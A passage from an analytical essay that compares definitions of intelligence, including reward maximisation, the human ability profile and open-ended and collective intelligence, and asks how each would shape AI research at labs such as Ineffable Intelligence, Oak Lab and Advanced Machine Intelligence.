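Each of these conceptions defines intelligence as one thing, whereas *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, uses a list of abilities. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. The paper's standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

The list has ten parts, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (released in 2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, because it didn't retain what it learned from one conversation to the next.

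AlphaZero collects almost as much reward in chess as anything can, yet it would score close to zero on the human profile, since it can't read, listen or remember a conversation. Legg and Hutter's measure would also give it a low score, because each trained copy plays only one of AlphaZero's three games. A fairer comparison of the profile with the reward view would use an agent that did well in thousands of environments through abilities people don't have, such as a bat's sonar. Those abilities would raise its score on a measure based on reward, but the human profile doesn't include them.

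Wang's requirements show what is wrong with that. A definition of intelligence has to apply to ordinary people, but it shouldn't depend on properties that only people have, because then animals and machines could be intelligent only by resembling us. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they are defining general intelligence at the human level, and that the public mostly wants to know how machines compare with people.

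The total can also be criticised because a simple average treats the ten abilities as if one could make up for another. Someone who couldn't form new memories would struggle to hold down a job, however good they were at mathematics, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare this weakness to amnesia. If they had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would have scored zero. That is too low for a system that millions of people found useful, so the best way of combining the scores is probably something between these two methods, but the theory behind the test doesn't determine which.

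People who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others, which is why psychologists find an overall score informative. GPT-5's results don't show this pattern. A total of 57% could describe a system that is mediocre at everything or one that is superb at half the abilities tested and useless at the rest, and the two would behave very differently.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper disagrees more deeply with this approach. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, not merely as a set of fixed capabilities. A system could in principle pass all ten parts because its developers had trained it on each one. Hendrycks and colleagues include on-the-spot reasoning and memory, which learning a new skill requires, but these make up only part of the total.

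The profile of ten abilities is easy to restate as reward maximisation, since we can give an agent a point for each question it answers correctly. But this doesn't support the reward view, because it builds into the reward the abilities that Silver and colleagues hoped to explain. The profile would support their hypothesis only if an agent acquired the abilities while pursuing some other goal.

### Open-ended and collective intelligence

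Passing a test means meeting a standard somebody has already set, but people also invent things nobody asked for. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have argued that having a goal can prevent such invention. Their best-known evidence is novelty search, a method they tested on a simulated robot in a maze.

Lehman and Stanley steered the robot with small neural networks, which they improved by a process like evolution, repeatedly copying the more successful ones with random changes. In the ordinary version, a network was successful if the robot finished close to the exit. In novelty search, it was successful if the robot finished somewhere unusual, as measured by the average distance to the nearest places where other robots had finished. If the three nearest were 2, 4 and 6 metres away, the novelty would be 4, however far the robot was from the exit.

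The harder of their two mazes had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot that tried to get closer usually got stuck. In their 2011 results, the ordinary version found a way through in only 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search did so in 39.

This result doesn't show that a perfect maximiser would fail, because the ordinary version didn't maximise its score. The highest score was at the exit, which the search never reached. The result counts against a particular way of learning from a particular reward, as does the pebble collector's failure to build its quarry. Novelty search also succeeded partly because of the walls. In an open field, a robot could keep finding unusual places by wandering further away.

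A defender can call novelty the reward, since it is a number. RL researchers already do something similar when they give agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. But novelty is an odd reward, because the same corner of the maze earns a lot on the first visit and almost nothing once many robots have finished there, so the state has to include where all the other robots have been. It also doesn't represent what the designer wants, which is for the robot to get out. It would be more natural to say that the reward is still 1 point for reaching the exit and that seeking novelty is a good way to find the exit.

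Stanley and Lehman would not accept that description in general, because they think nobody could have set the most valuable discoveries as goals. The first electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, but the inventors of the tubes were not trying to build computers. If an inventor in 1850 had been rewarded only for progress towards a computer, it's hard to see why they would have worked on tubes. Nobody could have written a reward for that work in advance, because its value to computing only became clear later.

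In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined open-endedness more exactly. A system is open-ended to an observer if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. Television static is always novel, but the observer can't learn anything from it. A clock is easy to learn and soon stops being novel. A research community that keeps making discoveries others can study and understand meets both conditions.

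An agent that has found the best policy for its task and stopped changing meets the standard of reward maximisation but not that of open-endedness, because it will never again produce anything new. A defender of reward maximisation could reward the agent for whatever teaches an observer most. That reward can be written down, but its value depends on an observer who keeps learning, so the agent can never settle on a final policy. Testing is at an early stage. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

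Intelligence can also be measured in groups, such as research communities, rather than in individuals. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and one common factor accounted for about 43% of the variation. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members. Later researchers have disagreed about how strong the factor is, but it is hard to dispute that a group can have abilities its members lack.

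A team with a shared aim fits the reward view easily. In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write and test programs for the same puzzle, and another agent then inspects and revises their answers. The team has one score, so we could treat it as a single agent.

Societies are different because their members want different things. A buyer and a seller may both gain from a market that neither designed, and trading may produce good prices without the market having a goal. When a group votes, its preferences can form a cycle, as with the three flatmates and their films, and then no reward can represent them. An economist could still score a society by its wealth or health, but the society isn't trying to maximise that score, and another economist could choose a different one. Silver and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a single agent, but this leaves them no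 way to describe a group's intelligence.

### Which definition does best?

Carnap's four criteria give a rough way to compare the conceptions. Chen applied them to reward, adaptation, learning efficiency and prediction, among others. The ratings below differ from Chen's in several places.

| Conception | Similarity to ordinary use | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Medium | High, once someone fixes the rewards and environments | High within RL | High |
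| Learning efficiency | Medium: leaves out experts | High in theory, lower in tests | High | Low |
| Adaptation | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Prediction | Medium: leaves out action | High | High | High |
| Human profile | High for people only | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Open-ended or collective | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

Chen rates learning efficiency poorly for similarity, mainly because of the children who learn faster than adults. But people do call a child who learns quickly intelligent, as Chen mentions, so a middling rating seems fairer. The definition's fruitfulness is easier to defend, because it helps researchers notice changes in what models can do. For example, ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for models that relied on pretraining alone, and scores rose sharply when models began to reason at length before answering.

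Adaptation is almost the reverse. According to Chen, 56% of the respondents to Monett and Lewis's survey agreed with Wang's definition, more than with any of the eight others offered, but nobody has turned it into a widely used test. Prediction rates best in the table, but it is incomplete because it doesn't count acting on a prediction, such as taking an umbrella to stay dry, as part of intelligence. Chen concludes that the Extended Predictive Hypothesis is the most satisfactory definition. It does improve on prediction in similarity, but it is somewhat less exact because observers may disagree about what counts as a benefit.

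No row does best on every criterion, and the criteria have no set weights. Wang describes the final choice as something like a weighted sum, with weights that differ between researchers. Someone comparing two factory robots may reasonably care most about exactness and choose reward as the measure. But comparing a child, a crow and a language model requires a measure that doesn't assume they all have the same goal.

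### What a successful restatement proves

A suitable reward can capture most of what matters in each rival conception, which might encourage defenders of the reward view. Restating learning efficiency and adaptation in terms of reward is useful because it specifies which lifetime, tasks and computing limits an engineer should use, and the resulting score could be low for a system that everyone had expected to do well. The active inference agent that skips one meal in ten and the group with circular preferences are real exceptions, but fairly narrow ones.

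Too many conceptions of intelligence can be restated as reward maximisation. We can write one reward for learning quickly, another for knowing a great deal, and a third for surprising an observer, and a system may do well on one and badly on the others. If all three count equally as reward maximisation, then saying that intelligence is reward maximisation doesn't help us decide which systems are more intelligent, which is what proponents of the rival conceptions disagree about.

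So the ease of restatement is a strength of reward as a notation, the subject of claim (c), but a weakness of claim (a), the definition. Claim (a) has definite content only if someone specifies which rewards and environments count. Legg and Hutter do specify this, so their definition excludes a great deal, including a chess computer that can do nothing else. Their choice of weights is open to dispute, but it makes the definition specific enough to argue about. A defender who answers every counterexample by changing the reward loses that specificity.

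Claim (b), that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, holds up better because it makes a prediction. If an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles came to learn quickly, forecast well and invent things, it would satisfy several of the rival conceptions at once, even though nobody had written them into its reward. Silver and colleagues could then say that reward explains why these abilities go together, but they would still need the rival definitions to describe what the agent had become.

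## What would researchers do differently under a broader conception?

Defenders of the reward-based view can express most rival conceptions of intelligence in terms of reward, but only after choosing the tasks, the agent's lifetime and how to score it. Engineers have to make those choices in any project, so a team's idea of intelligence could change what it builds even if everyone on the team accepts the use of rewards.

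### One kitchen robot, five projects

Suppose a company wants a robot that does chores in people's kitchens. The table shows how the project might depend on the company's idea of intelligence.

| Intelligence as | Training objective | Training environment | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Points for chores, minus breakages | One realistic simulated kitchen, restarted as often as necessary | Points per day after training |
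| Learning efficiency | A good standard after as little practice as possible | Thousands of kitchens, with a short stay in each | Hours of practice in a new kitchen |
| Continual adaptation | Steady performance while things change | One long life without restarts | Time to recover from each change, even years later |
| Prediction | Accurate forecasts of what the cameras will record | Videos of many homes, and some of the robot's own actions | Forecasting error, then whether plans based on the forecasts work |
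| Collective problem solving | A better result for the whole household | Several robots and people with different skills and wishes | Whether the group does better than its best member alone |

These projects would use 100,000 hours of training differently. A team that cares about total reward can train its robot in a single kitchen. A team that cares about learning efficiency might give the robot ten hours in each of 10,000 kitchens. For continual adaptation, one robot should learn continuously for all 100,000 hours, which would take a physical robot more than 11 years. A simulator could run faster, but it would prepare the robot only for the kinds of change its programmers had thought of. Few doctoral students can wait 11 years for a result, so even a department where everyone considered adaptation the essence of intelligence might favour other research.

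The length of the test matters as much as the reward. Suppose three robots each earn one point for a full day's chores, and the family rearranges the kitchen after 100 days.

| Robot | Before the change | After the change | Points in 30 days | Points in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-trained | 80% of chores from the first day | 50%, with no improvement | 24 | 530 |
| Quick learner, then fixed | Nothing for 5 days, then 90% | 50%, with no improvement | 22.5 | 535.5 |
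| Slow but always learning | Nothing for 20 days, then 80% | Nothing for 20 days, then 80% | 8 | 768 |

A company that tested its robots for a month would abandon the one that does best over three years. A team that thought of intelligence as continual adaptation would probably have run the longer test from the start, scoring the robots the same way.

### Two companies that agree about reward

David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on RL. It raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in April 2026, in Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major investment), according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Silver wants agents to learn by acting in simulated worlds and to discover things nobody has written down (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not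 found it*). The company will run on Google's cloud service and Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

Ineffable had no product in September, so the best evidence for its approach is its staff's earlier work. Three of Silver's six new cofounders had worked with him on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. But AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games and then improved through RL, so it is a weaker precedent than AlphaGo Zero for learning without human data.

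Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. They work from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any AI model to learn everything in advance, as Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. An agent in such a world would benefit from continual learning. Suppose a family keeps its cups in the left cupboard one month and the right cupboard the next, and a robot can remember only one location. If the robot stops learning, it will be wrong half the time, but if it updates its memory whenever it finds the cupboard empty, it will be wrong only about once a month. A robot with enough memory for the whole schedule could stop learning, but in Sutton and Javed's view no agent has enough memory for the whole world.

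Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, by contrast, kept its last million frames and repeatedly learned from random samples of them. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake" and say the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, Ineffable's simulated worlds will leave out much of what an agent needs to know.

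The best published result behind Oak Lab's approach comes from Sutton's group at the University of Alberta. The group trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. With standard training, the network gradually lost its ability to learn, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a far simpler model would manage. A method called continual backpropagation prevented this by regularly resetting a few of the network's least useful units. Sutton now says the ideas behind this method can also solve catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. That is a different problem, and the picture experiment doesn't show that the method solves it.

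Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. This leaves 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per parameter each second. Even efficient memory chips typically use more than that to deliver one 16-bit number, so the agent couldn't read every parameter even once a second. It would have to leave most of them unused most of the time, or run on a new kind of hardware.

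Oak Lab hasn't disclosed how much money it has. Nichols (2026), in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, reports that those two firms and Amplify Partners led a funding round announced in November. Flying Fish, an early investor in Ineffable, also took part. Silver and Sutton co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and the essay on the era of experience, but their companies disagree about simulators and how agents should learn, so a shared belief in reward evidently leaves much undecided.

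### Prediction, puzzles and invention

Yann LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. The company builds world models, which predict what will happen next, including the results of an agent's own actions. LeCun's preferred design predicts a summary of a scene instead of every pixel, so a kitchen robot using it wouldn't have to predict how each leaf of a houseplant will move.

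V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's colleagues at Meta released in 2025, is the best evidence for this approach. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robots. It could then control a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory, where it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. The researchers gave the model a picture of the desired result, and it predicted the outcomes of several sequences of moves and chose the sequence whose outcome best matched the picture. The model learned about the world by prediction, but it still needed someone to specify a goal before it could act.

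The ARC Prize Foundation uses prizes and public rankings to encourage systems that learn efficiently. It offered just over $1 million in 2024, about a thousandth of what Ineffable raised. The contest attracts projects that developers of large models would be unlikely to fund. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system that searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples. It has no neural network, and anyone can read its reasoning.

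AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this with the top three results on the private puzzles in 2025, which cost over 5,000 times as much, though public and private scores aren't strictly comparable. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. That is only about a third of the 2026 winner's score, so an efficiency contest can sustain work on an unfashionable method without making it the top scorer.

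Open-endedness researchers build systems that keep producing new things. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented in 2025, a coding agent rewrites its own program. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, because a poor version may lead to a good one several steps later. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a test of repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%. When the researchers allowed it to build only on the latest version, it improved much less. The system still used test scores to decide which versions to develop further, so even this research relied on something like a reward.

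### Google DeepMind's several routes

Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes four routes to superintelligence in the November 2026 essay *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026). A longer paper gives the details. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues define superintelligence roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Their routes are:

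- larger models with more data and computing power
- new algorithms or designs that depart from today's methods
- large groups of cooperating agents
- AI systems that help to build better AI systems

RL can contribute to all of these, but none depends on it alone. Genewein and colleagues mention training models with RL from the beginning only as one example of a possible new design. They also say that training after pretraining, much of it RL on artificial tasks, has begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

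The route through groups comes closest to treating intelligence as collective. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) similarly suggest that general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Genewein and colleagues are cautious about the evidence, and think today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation. Ten identical robots can search a house for a lost key in a tenth of the time, but they can't open the door without it if none of them can pick a lock. Research on collective intelligence would have to study how agents come to differ and how they divide up work.

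Legg and Hutter are among the paper's 14 authors. The paper still uses their 2007 measure of intelligence, with AIXI at the top of the scale, so a rejection of the reward-based definition can hardly explain why it chose such varied routes. It also uses AIXI to argue for pretraining. AIXI needs to predict its environment as well as plan, and recent theoretical work suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. On this argument, someone who defines intelligence by reward has a reason to spend money on prediction.

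### Planning without a reward function

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose a more radical change. They remove the reward function from the equations that an agent uses to plan, and replace it with goals and constraints. For each state, the agent calculates its best chance of success:

chance = the highest value, over all actions, of g × c + (1 − g) × c × (expected chance from the next state)

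Here g is the probability that the action completes the goal, and c is the probability that it breaks no constraint. Suppose a robot must carry a glass to a cupboard without dropping it. A short route takes one step across a wet floor, with a 90% chance of staying upright. A dry route takes three steps, with a 99% chance of staying upright on each. The robot's chance of success is 0.9 by the short route and 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 by the dry one, so it takes the dry route. It would consider speed only if the two chances were equal.

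An ordinary RL agent with a reward of 1 for putting the glass away and a γ of 0.9 would instead choose the wet route. That route is worth 0.9 to it, and the dry one 0.9² × 0.97 ≈ 0.79. Its values also combine risk and delay, so 0.81 could mean an 81% chance of immediate success or certain success on the third step. Ringstrom and Schrater object that this makes a reward-maximising agent's plans hard to interpret. Their agent records how likely each skill is to succeed or fail, and where and when.

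These records allow skills to be combined. If the robot has a 95% chance of unloading a glass safely and then a 97% chance of putting it away, the whole job has a 92% chance of success. When the goal changes, the robot can reuse its skills in a different order. In the paper's main example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain door, and drink enough water on the way.

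Ringstrom and Schrater's equation for the chance of success is compatible with the reward hypothesis, which they call "a barrier to progress" on problems of this kind. If we call g × c the reward and (1 − g) × c the discount, the equation becomes an ordinary reward equation with a discount that varies from step to step, which Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows. However, the rule that puts speed strictly after success does depart from the hypothesis, because an absolute priority violates the continuity axiom.

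The proposal is useful in practice because the agent stores skills that a team can check and recombine. A team that adopted it would spend more time building these skills and less time adjusting rewards. The team would also need a good model of the kitchen, because the equations start from the probabilities of moving between states.

### The case for keeping the narrow concept

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers tried to encode what grandmasters understand, but deep search on special hardware defeated Kasparov. General methods also won in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton recommends search and learning because both keep improving as computers get faster. On this view, researchers would give the robot a simple objective and plenty of computing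 power instead of designing its curiosity, memory and manners separately.

This is a good argument against building in a list of human abilities, but it gives no reason to prefer reward to prediction, because pretraining also combines a simple objective with enormous computing power. Genewein and colleagues add that raw search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, even in chess. If a player has 35 legal moves in every position, looking six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. A method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice gives the same answer and needs only about 86,000 in the best case. More computing power helps, but much of the progress comes from finding such shortcuts. Sutton could reply that this shortcut is a general method, since it works in other games and contains no knowledge specific to chess.

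A single score also lets researchers compare results. For Atari games they usually convert points into a percentage:

score = (agent's points − random player's points) / (person's points − random player's points)

If random play gets 100 points, a person 1,100 and an agent 600, the agent scores 50%. By 2020 a DeepMind program had beaten the human benchmark in all 57 standard games. Researchers could not have tracked this progress so clearly if they had disagreed about what to measure. An average score can still mislead, since an agent that got 5,700% on one game and zero on the other 56 would average 100%. Researchers therefore often report the median too.

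RL has also produced discoveries that rival approaches have to match. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated matrix multiplication as a game with a penalty for every step. For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, it found a method that needs 47 multiplications, while the best known method had needed 49. The researchers did not have to define mathematical creativity to get this result. A narrow concept of intelligence is especially useful when people know what result they want but not how to get it.

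### Abilities without an obvious reward

Critics of the narrow concept argue that it leads researchers to neglect abilities they can't easily score. A doctoral student, for example, might pass over curiosity to work on improving a game score. A team building a household robot to a deadline will try to stop it breaking plates before teaching it to notice that a grandparent has become unusually quiet, or to know when a family would prefer to do the cooking themselves.

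Broader conceptions of intelligence don't automatically solve this problem. A team that measured forecasting error could also overlook the quiet grandparent, because most of what a camera records is walls and furniture. A test of learning speed would have the same gap if it included only chores. The problem is partly one of measurement, and teams that never use the word "reward" face it too.

However, the reward view may make the neglect easier to excuse. Researchers who expect social intelligence to emerge from a rich enough environment have less reason to study it directly, while those who consider it a separate part of intelligence will at least notice that they have no test for it. This expectation doesn't prevent direct study of particular abilities, since RL researchers do study curiosity, and it is hard to say how much more of this work there would otherwise have been.

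### What else steers research?

The available hardware may influence what researchers do more than any definition of intelligence. Sara Hooker argues in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often win because they suit existing hardware and software, not because they are better. The main method for training neural networks was well known by the late 1980s, but they became dominant only after researchers adapted graphics processors, which companies had developed largely for video games. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with a few graphics processors.

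The same hardware puts Oak Lab at a disadvantage. A graphics processor is efficient when it processes many examples at once. With a batch of 1,000 stored examples, it can fetch each parameter from memory once and use it 1,000 times. An agent that learns from each moment as it happens and then discards it has to fetch the parameters again for every moment. Replaying stored data is therefore attractive whatever a team believes about intelligence. Ineffable's plan suits existing hardware better, because a data centre can run thousands of simulated worlds in parallel.

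Changing a benchmark can redirect research without changing the definition of intelligence. The 2015 Atari agent practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, while the human tester had about two hours. For years the standard score gave no credit for learning faster. In 2019 researchers proposed a version of the test that limits agents to about two hours of play. By 2021 the program EfficientZero had a median score of 109% of the human level under this limit, using a learned model of each game to get more out of its practice. The games and rewards were the same, but the limit gave researchers a reason to work on learning efficiency.

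Businesses will pay for an agent that can do office work, which also gives investors a reason to fund environments for training one, even if they have never thought about the nature of intelligence. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments that train and test AI agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato, which builds simulated jobs, raised $16 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*). More simulated offices will make RL on office tasks easier for everyone.

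In the DeepMind paper, Genewein and colleagues, including people who helped to create the reward-based definition, acknowledge that "arguably modern AI developments are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory," the theory behind AIXI.

Concepts probably matter most to founders who already have money and a reputation. Silver and LeCun raised similar amounts within about a month of each other, although they disagree about how much RL matters. Their investors may have been paying for their records more than their theories. But the theories do affect how they spend the money, since Silver is hiring people who trained game-playing agents while LeCun's company builds predictive models. Oak Lab will be a harder test of whether theory guides research, because its idea of learning conflicts with the most efficient way to use today's processors. If its researchers start storing and replaying data,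 hardware will have influenced them more than the big world hypothesis did.
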